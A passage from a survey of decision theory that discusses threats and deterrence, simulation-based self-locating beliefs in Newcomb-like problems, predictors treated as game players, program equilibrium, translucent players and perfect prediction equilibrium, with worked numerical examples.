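This result is stranger when the predictor is more accurate. If the rival could read the monopolist's intentions perfectly and always stayed out when the monopolist meant to fight, the threat would bring in an extra $3 million a year and never lead to a price war. The threat would still fail the revised account's test, because the test depends on how carrying out the plan would go if the threat failed to deter the rival, even though that can't happen here. The account therefore rules out the off-path choices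 that benefit the agent most.

Gauthier concedes that a rational agent may be unable to make a threat that would save it from serious misfortune. But he does not think returning to his first account would solve the problem, because an agent that carried out an apocalyptic threat would knowingly continue on a course to disaster. An agent's expectations change over time, and he sees no way to define its reasons so that acting on them is best from every point in its life.

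He also suggests that the rational response to people who make threats may be a policy of resisting them. The man facing blackmail cannot rely on such a policy if he expects only one demand. Refusing would ruin him, whereas without a plan to refuse he would have lost only $1, so he should pay under the revised account.

### Machines and changes of character

Someone who denies that retaliation is rational can still defend deterrence. A threat needs something that will carry it out, but this need not be a person choosing rationally. Kavka mentions machines that retaliate automatically, people known to be eager to punish the offence, and the defender's own future self after a change of character. Brams and Kilgour similarly objected to Gauthier's first account that its calculation of when deterrence is worthwhile makes sense only if precommitments ensure that the threat will be carried out.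 A nation with an automatic system has nothing left to decide after an attack. If it relies instead on a leader whose character has changed, his retaliation may be a case of Parfit's rational irrationality.

These devices have drawbacks. A machine would retaliate even if some unforeseen fact made it better to hold back. Changing a leader's desires so that he values revenge for its own sake would make retaliation serve his ends, but it may also make him irrational. Kroon notes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) that it would do so if a rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends, as some people who think rationality requires more than efficiency might hold.

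Gauthier's argument about the couch suggests another reply. If it is rational to pay for a machine that will retaliate, it should be better still to resolve to retaliate and save the cost of the machine. Gauthier used the same reasoning to argue that the man should drink the toxin without being strapped down, and the argument does not depend on whether the commitment has turned out well. If it works, it also supports retaliation, and with it the account of plans that Gauthier gave up. If it fails for retaliation because a clear-headed leader would see that retaliating no longer did any good, it seems to fail for the toxin too.

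Gauthier can treat the two cases differently only by comparing each outcome with what would have happened without the commitment. The man who drinks the toxin has a million dollars he would not otherwise have, while the leader who retaliates has no comparable gain. Kavka would answer that the man keeps the million even if he doesn't drink the toxin.

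## The view that the agent may itself be the prediction

The man with the toxin, the traveller in town and the agent looking into transparent boxes all seem to choose after the predictor has acted, and the arguments so far assume that they know this. They might not know it if the predictor makes her forecast by *simulation*, running a copy of the agent's reasoning and noting what the copy chooses. The copy deliberates exactly as the agent does, and it too believes that the predictor has already made her forecast. A deliberating agent therefore cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the copy. If it is the copy, the predictor has not yet acted, and its choice will cause her to pay or withhold the reward.

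A follower of CDT could then reach some of the policy view's verdicts while still choosing by causal consequences alone. Only its *self-locating beliefs* would have to change, which are beliefs about where in the world the agent is, as opposed to what the world is like. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) trace the idea to several earlier writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, and work out its limits.

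### Even odds of being the copy

Suppose an agent in the original Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely that it is the real chooser and that it is a perfect copy. If it is the copy, taking one box makes the predictor fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If it is the real chooser, taking one box costs it $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

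So CDT recommends taking one box. It would do so even if the agent thought it was much more likely to be real than to be the copy, as long as the probability of being the copy was above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

A reader of *Simulation aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the predictor acts before the agent, so the choice would have to affect the past. The reply was that an agent that may be the simulation may also be acting before the predictor. The simulated copy chooses first, the predictor then fills the box, and the real agent opens it last, so no influence runs backwards in time. An FDT agent treats itself as settling both the forecast and the real choice at once, whereas on the simulation view the agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

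### Seeing an empty box

Under rule B of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one empty. She can find this out by simulating the agent and showing the copy an empty large box. The most profitable strategy is to leave the small box if the large one is empty and to take both if it is full. If the simulation is perfect, a real agent with this strategy never sees an empty large box, because the copy leaves the small box and the predictor then fills the large one. An agent that expects to follow this strategy and sees an empty large box should therefore conclude that it is the copy.

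Under CDT, the agent should now walk away. If it does, the real agent will find a full box, take both and get $1,001,000. If it takes the small box, the real agent will find the large one empty and, following the same strategy, leave with nothing. An agent that sees a full box knows that it is real, because the predictor never simulates that situation. It gains $1,000 by taking both. Each choice in the strategy therefore has the best causal consequences, given that the agent is following the strategy. A strategy with this property is called *ratifiable*.

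An agent that expects to take the small box on seeing the large one empty cannot be sure that it is the copy, because the real agent will see an empty box too. But if it is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent, and would take both boxes if both were full, leaving the small box is better by $499,500 on average, so its plan to take the small box is not ratifiable.

Bonanno's definition of rational choice seemed to rule out walking away from an empty box, because neither action available to the agent led to a million dollars. That is true for the real agent, but the copy's walking away does lead to a million dollars, which someone else collects.

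The argument also works if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose she runs the simulation in 98 games out of 100 and tosses a coin in the other two to decide whether to fill the box. She is then right 99% of the time. In 100 games with an agent that follows the winning strategy, 98 copies and on average one real agent see an empty large box. So an agent that sees one should be about 99% confident that it is the copy, and it leaves the small box. The one real agent among the 99 gives up $1,000 and gets nothing for it, as the policy view says it should.

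In these examples, the agent's beliefs about its location depend partly on what it expects to do. This can make a decision unstable. In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has already moved or will move after watching it choose. If the agent expects to take both boxes, it has reason to think its choice will affect the contents, so it should take one. If it expects to take one, it has reason to think the contents are settled, so it should take both. Rule B doesn't cause this instability, because leaving the small box is better whichever choice the agent expects to make.

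### Whose money is it?

The copy will never spend any of the million. If the agent cares only about money that it will receive itself, its choice doesn't matter to it if it is the copy, and taking one box costs it $1,000 if it is real. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes again. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) requires, among other conditions, that participants in a genuine Newcomb's problem have no wish to affect what any other participant receives. If the copy counts as another participant, that condition removes its reason to have the box filled.

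The copy doesn't have to be very generous for the argument to work. At even odds, taking one box is better as long as the copy values each dollar that goes to the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent of its own. The copy also has the real agent's memories and plans, so it may not see the real agent as someone else. Cooper and colleagues build shared concern into their model by using a single utility function to rank the ways the whole episode can end, no matter which instance of the agent is choosing. Vladimir Nesov avoids the question differently in a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021). He points out that an agent's policy determines which instances of the agent exist, as well as what they do, and he takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm they all carry out. An agent that thinks of itself this way doesn't need to ask which instance it is,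 but this brings it closer to UDT.

### Could the agent tell?

If an agent could recognise a simulation, it could take one box there and both boxes outside, and leave with $1,001,000 because the predictor had forecast its real choice wrongly. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, replies that a simulation would not serve its purpose if the agent knew it was in one. A predictor who is nearly always right must be using simulations that agents can't recognise, or some other method.

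She also can't remove the doubt by telling the real agent that it is real. If the copy hears the same words, they don't help the agent tell which one it is. If the copy doesn't hear them, her simulation doesn't match the real agent's situation.

Rule B is an exception, because an agent that sees a full box can infer that it is real and not simulated. As the objection describes, the agent then behaves well only in the situation the predictor simulates. This doesn't make her forecast wrong, because she was predicting only what the agent would do if the box were empty.

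### Predictors that do not simulate

A predictor could also look for statistical patterns. Neal mentions facts such as a participant's age, birthplace and course grades, and argues that realistic predictors could use such patterns to be right often enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. This kind of predictor doesn't run a copy of the participant's thoughts, so the participant can be sure of being real. Neal concludes that the participant should take both boxes.

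Neal thinks that only an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts could make predictions nearly perfect. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulated participant would have experiences just like the real one's. In that case, he says, CDT recommends taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, the participant may do best by choosing at random.

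On Neal's account, CDT's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works, while on the policy view, all that matters is how well her forecasts track the agent's policy. So a follower of CDT should respond differently to two predictors who are equally accurate under rule B if one simulates the agent and the other consults a table.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. Whether something counts as an instance of the agent might depend only on how it behaves or functions. A perfect prediction always matches the agent's choice, so the agent could treat it as an exact copy. This is less convincing when the prediction comes from a table of birthplaces and is wrong a quarter of the time. They ask whether CDT can still reach the best policy in such cases through reasonable self-locating beliefs.

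### Halfing and thirding

They start with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. An agent that takes only the opaque box averages $750,000, and one that takes both averages $251,000. The predictor could reach this accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated copy takes only that box. What probability should an agent facing the boxes assign to being the copy?

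This is the same question as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. *Halfers* answer one half, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing new. *Thirders* answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

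In the same way, the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses once if the predictor's coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of one half and splits it evenly between the copy and the real agent, so the copy gets one quarter. A thirder gives each of the three possible positions one third. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends taking one box either way, by a margin of $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

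With a larger small prize, the two beliefs can lead to different choices. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. Taking one box still averages $750,000, and taking both averages $650,000. For a thirder, CDT values one box at

⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000 ≈ $66,667

more than both. For a halfer the difference is

¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000,

so a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes and does worse on average.

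CDT works better with thirding because a small change in the agent's policy affects every instance that follows the policy. The change's effect on the *ex ante* payoff is therefore the sum of its causal effects at each point where an instance chooses, weighted by how often that point occurs. Thirding uses the same weights, scaled to add up to one. An average of 1.5 instances choose in this problem, so one box's advantage of $66,667 under CDT with thirding is multiplied by 1.5 to give its *ex ante* advantage of $100,000.

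EDT works better with halfing. An EDT agent already takes its own choice as evidence of what the other instance chooses. If it also gave extra weight to tails because two instances choose there, it would count the same benefit twice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both combinations, CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with generalised double halfing, as alternatives to choosing the best policy *ex ante*. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* discusses using decision problems like these to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. The two combinations show one difficulty with that method, because whether a belief leads to good choices depends on the decision theory paired with it.

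### Policies and dependants

Cooper and colleagues then set up a general model. The agent's policy π₀ gives a probability for each available action. Some parts of the world, called *dependants*, have behaviour that depends on this policy, such as a predictor, a twin who reasons similarly, or an exact copy. For each dependant *j*, a *dependence function* *F*ⱼ turns the agent's policy into the dependant's policy, so πⱼ = *F*ⱼ(π₀). For an exact copy, *F*ⱼ(π₀) = π₀. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the 75% accurate predictor fills the opaque box with probability *F*(*p*) = ¼ + ½*p*. The agent only has to regard its own policy as evidence about the dependant's, so the dependence need not be causal.

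The world moves through a series of states. Each state belongs to one dependant, which draws an action from its policy, and the action determines the chances of the next state. The agent's utility depends on the final state. In this model, *generalised thirding* gives each non-final state *s* the probability

E[#(*s*)] / Σ E[#(*s′*)],

where #(*s*) is the number of times that state occurs and the sum runs over all non-final states.

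Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if every dependant is an exact copy, any *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable for an agent that combines CDT with generalised thirding. Cooper and colleagues can use this result wherever they can replace a dependant with a set of simulations. For this, the dependant must behave as if it drew some fixed number of actions from the agent's policy and responded only to those. They prove that the replacement is possible exactly when the dependence function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients.

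The function *F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails this test. It is zero at *p* = 0, so the dependant must never act if every simulation returns "no". It equals one at *p* = ½, so the dependant must be certain to act there. But however many simulations the dependant runs, there is some chance at *p* = ½ that they all return "no".

Their main example does allow a simulation model. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory, faces the choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she thinks Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

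Theodora would behave this way if, at each waking, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 probability of being in her sister's head. Her best policy *ex ante* is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and this policy is ratifiable.

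### Generalised Generalised Thirding

In a second version of the story, Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking is √(0.8*p* + 0.1). No finite number of simulations can reproduce a square root exactly, but enough of them can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The best policies for these approximations converge on the best policies for the original problem.

The paper's more direct method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT), doesn't require simulations. Suppose the agent shifts its policy slightly towards an action *a*, by a small amount ε. GGT describes the dependant's response as

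*F*ⱼ(π₀ + ε(*a* − π₀)) ≈ *F*ⱼ(π₀) + ερⱼ(τⱼ(*a*) − *F*ⱼ(π₀)).

Dependant *j*'s policy moves towards some policy τⱼ(*a*), ρⱼ times as fast as the agent's policy moves. The agent then applies generalised thirding, but multiplies the expected number of occurrences of each state by the weight ρⱼ of the dependant that state belongs to. If the agent is dependant *j*, it assumes that choosing *a* makes the dependant follow τⱼ(*a*).

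In the second version, Dorothea also takes a drug, which makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. With weights of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who chooses twice, Dorothea's probability of being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself and gains her 0.6 on average if she is Theodora, so its expected value is

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

more than that of defecting. CDT therefore recommends cooperating, which is also the best policy *ex ante*.

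By the general theorem, if the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GGT exactly when no small shift towards any single action would raise the *ex ante* expected payoff. No such shift can improve on an *ex ante* optimal policy, so every such policy is ratifiable.

Dorothea's probability of being Theodora is hard to interpret as an ordinary belief, because her sister isn't simulating her in this version and the theorem allows infinitely many sets of weights, which give different probabilities but the same verdicts. Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies. A critic could reply that evidence about where Dorothea is ought to favour one of these probabilities over the others. The critic could also say that the dependence function, which records how her choice is evidence about Theodora's, brings in evidential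 reasoning that EDT uses openly.

### What the theorem leaves out

A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In the first version of Dorothea's problem, three policies are ratifiable: cooperating with a probability of 0, about 0.36, or about 0.88. Their average payoffs are roughly 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is the worst policy available to her. It is ratifiable because the payoff curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift in either direction barely changes the payoff. CDT allows the best policy here but doesn't rank it above the other two.

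The main theorem also gives the agent a single policy that cannot vary with what it sees, so it doesn't directly cover Transparent Newcomb. An appendix adds observations, with a separate set of probabilities for each one. The agent applies GGT to each set in turn while holding the others fixed, and the best overall policy is still ratifiable. Under rule B, if an agent that would leave the small box sees an empty large box, the appendix's formula gives a probability of one that the agent is the prediction, as in the argument above.

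Testing one observation at a time brings back the problem that led Dai to revise his first version of UDT. In the game where the agent's choices on heads and tails must match, asking for $10 both times is ratifiable, even though asking for $20 both times would pay twice as much.

The appendix also lets the agent think it might be something with different observations from its own. Without this, the argument would not apply to twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wore shoes of different colours. Each could see that she was not the other, so CDT would recommend defecting.

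The results require instances of the agent to randomise independently of each other. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has simulated a copy of the agent and put $3 in the box the copy did not take. If the agent and the copy toss separate coins to choose a box, the agent makes 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, the agent loses $1 whenever it takes a box, so its best policy is to take neither. But CDT favours taking a box whatever the agent believes about the copy's choice, and no adjustment to the agent's self-locating beliefs changes that.

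Dependence also has to be continuous. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which a predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if there was any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to follow this policy believes that if it is the real chooser, the wine is safe, so drinking would be better. It also believes that if it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So CDT recommends drinking, and the best policy is not ratifiable.

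The agent could avoid this conclusion by believing that the wine in front of it might be poisoned, but that has probability zero under its own policy. The paper proves that no theory of self-locating beliefs can solve the problem if it gives no weight to impossible states and takes exact copies of the agent seriously. A UDT agent leaves the bottle alone without needing to believe that the wine is poisoned, because it compares the policy of never drinking with policies that give drinking some chance.

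## The view that a predictor is another player

In most cases so far, the predictor follows a fixed rule and has no goals of her own. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2026 that a counterfactual predictor is better understood as another player in a game. In his account, she forecasts what the agent would do in some situation, then makes the move that is best for her given that forecast. If he is right, the payoffs from off-path choices are effects of commitment, which game theorists have studied for decades.

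Armstrong's simplest illustration is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Responders tend to reject lopsided offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A responder may get $50 out of $100 because she would have turned down $10, even if she is never offered $10. To anticipate such refusals, the proposer only needs a reasonably good idea of how people react to greedy offers.

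Armstrong's main example is a ransomware attack, adapted from a thought experiment called Bomb. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and leave a note demanding $100. The company can pay and recover the data, or refuse and lose it. A refusal also hurts the criminal, who has wasted a hack and risks trouble with the police. She therefore predicts the company's response first, and attacks only if she expects it to pay. Armstrong supposes that her prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

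Suppose the data is worth $10,000 and the criminal predicts correctly with probability *r*. A company that would pay loses 100*r* dollars on average, and one that would refuse loses 10,000(1 − *r*), so refusing is better when *r* is above about 99%. The calculation is the same as for the man facing blackmail, but the criminal now has a reason not to attack companies that would refuse. If she gains $100 from a company that pays and loses $50 on one that refuses, she expects to profit from attacking whenever she thinks the chance of payment is above one third.

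### Giving the predictor something to want

Armstrong says that we can always rewrite a counterfactual predictor as a player who maximises her own utility. This is easy in Transparent Newcomb. For rule A, suppose the predictor gains 1 if she fills the large box and the agent leaves the small one, loses 1 if she fills it and the agent takes both, and gets 0 if she leaves it empty. Her best move is to fill the large box exactly when the agent, seeing it full, would leave the small one, as rule A requires.

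Suppose rule B gives her 0 for filling the large box. If she leaves it empty, she gains 1 when the agent takes the $1,000 and loses 1 when it walks away with nothing. She therefore leaves the box empty only if the agent would take the $1,000. An agent that would walk away is making a threat, and she responds by filling the box.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to rewrite. Omega acts only if the coin lands heads, and the agent acts only if it lands tails. If Omega cares only about how the game ends, rewarding the agent on heads is worth the same to it whether or not the agent would have paid on tails. No assignment of payoffs to the endings makes Omega reward only agents that would pay, so we have to give it a preference about the agent's strategy. The predictor in the game with L and R needs such a preference too, because an agent that plays L ends the game the same way whether it would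 have picked a or b.

Armstrong's claim is therefore true if a player can care about what others would have done. But these cases are most like ordinary commitment when the predictor's move determines whether the agent reaches the situation the prediction is about. The ransomware attacker loses something if her forecast is wrong, whereas Omega, in counterfactual mugging, loses nothing by being wrong unless we stipulate that it does.

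### An entry game

A small version of the monopolist's problem shows how accurate a forecast has to be for a threat to be worth making. An incumbent firm earns 2 if a rival stays out of its market, 1 if the rival enters and the incumbent accepts the entry, and 0 if the rival enters and the incumbent fights. The rival enters only if it forecasts acceptance, and its forecast is right with probability *p*.

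| Incumbent's policy | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | rival stays out: 2 | rival enters and meets a fight: 0 | 2*p* |
| Accept | rival enters: 1 | rival stays out: 2 | 2 − *p* |

Fighting is the better policy when 2*p* exceeds 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the agent gains no more by deterring the rival than it loses in a fight. At an accuracy of 90%, a fighter averages 1.8 and an accepter 1.1. If the forecast is perfect, no fight takes place and the fighter always earns 2.

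This calculation assumes that the rival always acts on its forecast. If the rival is a player with its own payoffs, we have to check that acting on it is in the rival's interest. Suppose the rival earns 0 by staying out, 1 by entering and being accepted, and −1 by entering and being fought, and a share *q* of incumbents would fight. If the forecast is 90% accurate, the rival should act on it only if *q* is between 10% and 90%.

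Even with the same predictor, the value of a choice an agent never carries out can depend on what other agents like it would do. Suppose only 5% of incumbents would fight. Out of 1,000 incumbents, the rival correctly identifies 45 of the 50 fighters but mistakes 95 of the 950 accepters for fighters. When it forecasts a fight, the chance of meeting one is only 45/140, or about 32%, so it should enter anyway. A lone fighter among accepters then has to fight every rival and earns 0. If 95% of incumbents would fight, the rival should stay out even when it forecasts acceptance, and the few accepters earn 2 without threatening anyone.

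Thomas Schelling illustrated the advantages of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a house buyer who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, she cannot expect him to pay more. The buyer gains because the seller can see that he has changed his own incentives. The fighter in the entry game has made no such bet. If a rival enters, fighting still lowers the fighter's payoff by 1, and the fighter gains from its policy only because the rival foresees that it would fight anyway.

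A firm without a predictor can try to show what it would do by fighting early rivals. Reinhard Selten examined this in his 1978 chain-store game, in which a chain with branches in twenty towns faces a possible rival in each, one town after another. With the payoffs above, accepting every rival earns the chain 20, while fighting the first and thereby deterring the other nineteen would earn it 38. But in the last town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it should accept. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a fight there would not deter the last one, so it expects acceptance too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain accepts everywhere. Selten found the argument logically correct, but said that in the chain's place he would still fight in the early towns. In the entry game, a firm in a single town has no earlier rivals to fight, but its rival can learn from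 a sufficiently accurate forecast how the firm would respond.

### Programs that read each other

Several formal theories let a player's strategy respond to another player's strategy, not only to that player's moves. In *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit computer programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other's code before it returns an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

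In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program proposed by Tennenholtz, which later writers call CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither player should deviate, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, and a player who submits one can get at most 1.

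When two copies meet, the instruction to defect against other programs never runs. Without that instruction, each copy would cooperate with everyone, and a player could submit a program that always defects and get a payoff of 3. Cooperation therefore depends on what each program would do against opponents it does not meet.

This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to end cooperation, because the programs are no longer identical. Both then defect and get 1, even though they would behave the same way against every other opponent.

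One repair is to have the programs look for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, a program from earlier work by Andrew Critch and others. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system never proves anything false, so no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates. The outcome is less obvious when two copies meet, since each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

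The two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. Let *S* be the statement that both copies cooperate. If there is a short enough proof of *S*, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a proof system can show that *S* would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove *S*. A version of his theorem for proofs of limited length extends this result to real programs. Each copy finds its proof without waiting for the other.

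Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that always start by simulating the other will never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, one of the simulations eventually cooperates without simulating its opponent, and the others all copy it. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 steps on average. A player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.10 when ε is 5%. The player would get 2 by cooperating, so defecting is worse for any ε below one half.

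### Players who may give themselves away

People usually can't read each other's source code, but they may notice when someone is about to let them down. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls a player *translucent* if she believes that changing her strategy might cause the others to change theirs. In its example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm discusses its decision privately, but the discussion may leak, and a firm that learned it was about to be sued would sue too.

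Suppose suing is worth $1 million, the penalty is $20 million, and each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a decision to sue would leak. If a firm expects the other not to sue, then not suing is worth nothing, while suing is worth $1 million minus an expected $2 million in penalties, so it should not sue. The same holds whenever the probability of a leak times the penalty exceeds the reward. Halpern and Pass joke that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

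Neither firm sues, so neither has to retaliate. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, the firms do not know each other's full plans. Each needs only a belief about how the other would react. Halpern and Pass define a rational player as one who compares her current strategy with each alternative, taking into account the reaction she would expect if she switched. They then ask what players can do if all of them are rational and would still believe each other to be rational even if they switched strategies.

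The answer rules out very little. A strategy is unacceptable only if some alternative does better in its worst case than the strategy does in its best case, perhaps after other unacceptable strategies have been removed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating can yield as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so cooperating is acceptable. Defecting is also acceptable. If players believe that changing their own strategy would not change the others' strategies and beliefs, the theory gives the same results as ordinary game theory and rules out cooperation.

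Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Suppose a player can pay *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. She intends to pay, believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and thinks that if she changed her mind, the other would notice with probability α and defect. Cooperating is worth β*b* − *c* to her and defecting is worth (1 − α)β*b*, so she should cooperate if

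αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

If cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $3, and she thinks the other player is 80% likely to cooperate, α must be at least 42%. If the benefit is $10, 12.5% is enough. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. But participants in these experiments usually play anonymously over computers, so nobody can see them change their minds. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they arguably don't apply. If so, the condition may explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't show that they gain by cooperating.

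#### Gauthier's cooperators and Binmore's objection

Gauthier had earlier used the word "translucent" in a broader argument about morality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares people who always maximise their own payoff with *constrained maximizers*, who cooperate with anyone they believe will cooperate in return. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps: it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because this disposition brings the greatest benefit one can practically get from dealing with similar people, and it is then rational to act on the disposition.

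This disposition benefits an agent only if people can detect it well enough. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, and pairs of people meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma above. Let *a* be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *e* the probability that a constrained maximizer is fooled by an ordinary maximizer when they meet. Constrained maximizers get an average payoff of 1 + ½*a* − ½*e*, and ordinary maximizers get 1 + *e*. Constrained maximizers do better only if *a* is more than three times *e*. If they make up just a tenth of the population, *a* has to be more than eleven times *e*, because they meet each other less often.

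The game theorist Ken Binmore doubts that people can read dispositions so well. Binmore (2006) calls the idea that they can the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and traces it to Charles Darwin, who considered at length, but rejected, the idea that involuntary expressions reliably reveal such dispositions. Binmore says game theorists reject it for much the same reasons. Poor detection is a serious problem for Gauthier, but it does not refute an argument about what would benefit an agent if detection were good.

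Binmore's other objection would apply even to a perfect lie detector. If players can see each other's dispositions before they act, they are playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, one in which choosing a disposition is an earlier, visible move. Cooperation may be rational in that game, but it doesn't follow that it is rational in the original, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Bonanno quotes William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who treat the independence of the players' choices as built into any game written as a table.

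Armstrong can accept this objection, since he also thinks the predictor changes the game. A correspondent quoted in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) suggested much the same to Nate Soares. The correspondent thought that the usual decision theories lacked a way to write down problems with predictors but were not wrong, and that game theorists would get the right answers once someone properly specified these problems.

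The objection still matters for an agent that never had a chance to choose its disposition. Binmore's larger game has an early move at which the agent decides what kind of player to be, but the traveller whose car breaks down without warning never got to make that move.

### When everyone predicts everyone

In the theories described so far, players can foresee one another but may still be uncertain how the game will end. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, by Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, extends the one-boxer's reasoning to every player. All the players know the outcome from the start, so they look for an outcome that can still happen when everyone knows it in advance.

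In the paper's assurance game, Peter can stop at once, which gives both players 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or take advantage of him, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, she would take advantage of him, so he stops.

Suppose instead that both knew from the start that Mary would take advantage of Peter. He would then stop, because 0 is better than −1, and she would never get the chance. An outcome that could not happen if it were foreseen cannot be the solution, so the theory eliminates it. Of the two outcomes left, Peter prefers the one in which he trusts Mary and gets 1. Mary reasons that if she were going to take advantage of him, he would have known and stopped, so she cooperates. By the same reasoning, Parfit's traveller gets out of the desert and pays.

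For longer games, the method starts at the root and works forwards. At each choice the players reach, they rule out any outcome that the player choosing would avoid if he foresaw it, because some other branch is sure to be better for him. Once every outcome left in one branch is better for him than any in the others, he takes that branch. Fourny and his coauthors prove that exactly one outcome survives and that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other outcome would be better for both players.

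The theorem covers finite games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, and chance plays no part. It does not apply to counterfactual mugging, because that involves a coin toss. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the approach to games in which players do not see every earlier move. If such a game has no ties in the payoffs, it has at most one equilibrium of this kind. The equilibrium may not exist, but if it does, it is Pareto optimal.

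The entry game meets all the conditions of the original theorem. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent accepts it, and −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights. If the rival foresaw a fight, it would stay out, so the theory eliminates the fight. The rival then chooses between 0 and 1, so it enters, and the incumbent accepts and gets 1. Ordinary backward induction gives the same result.

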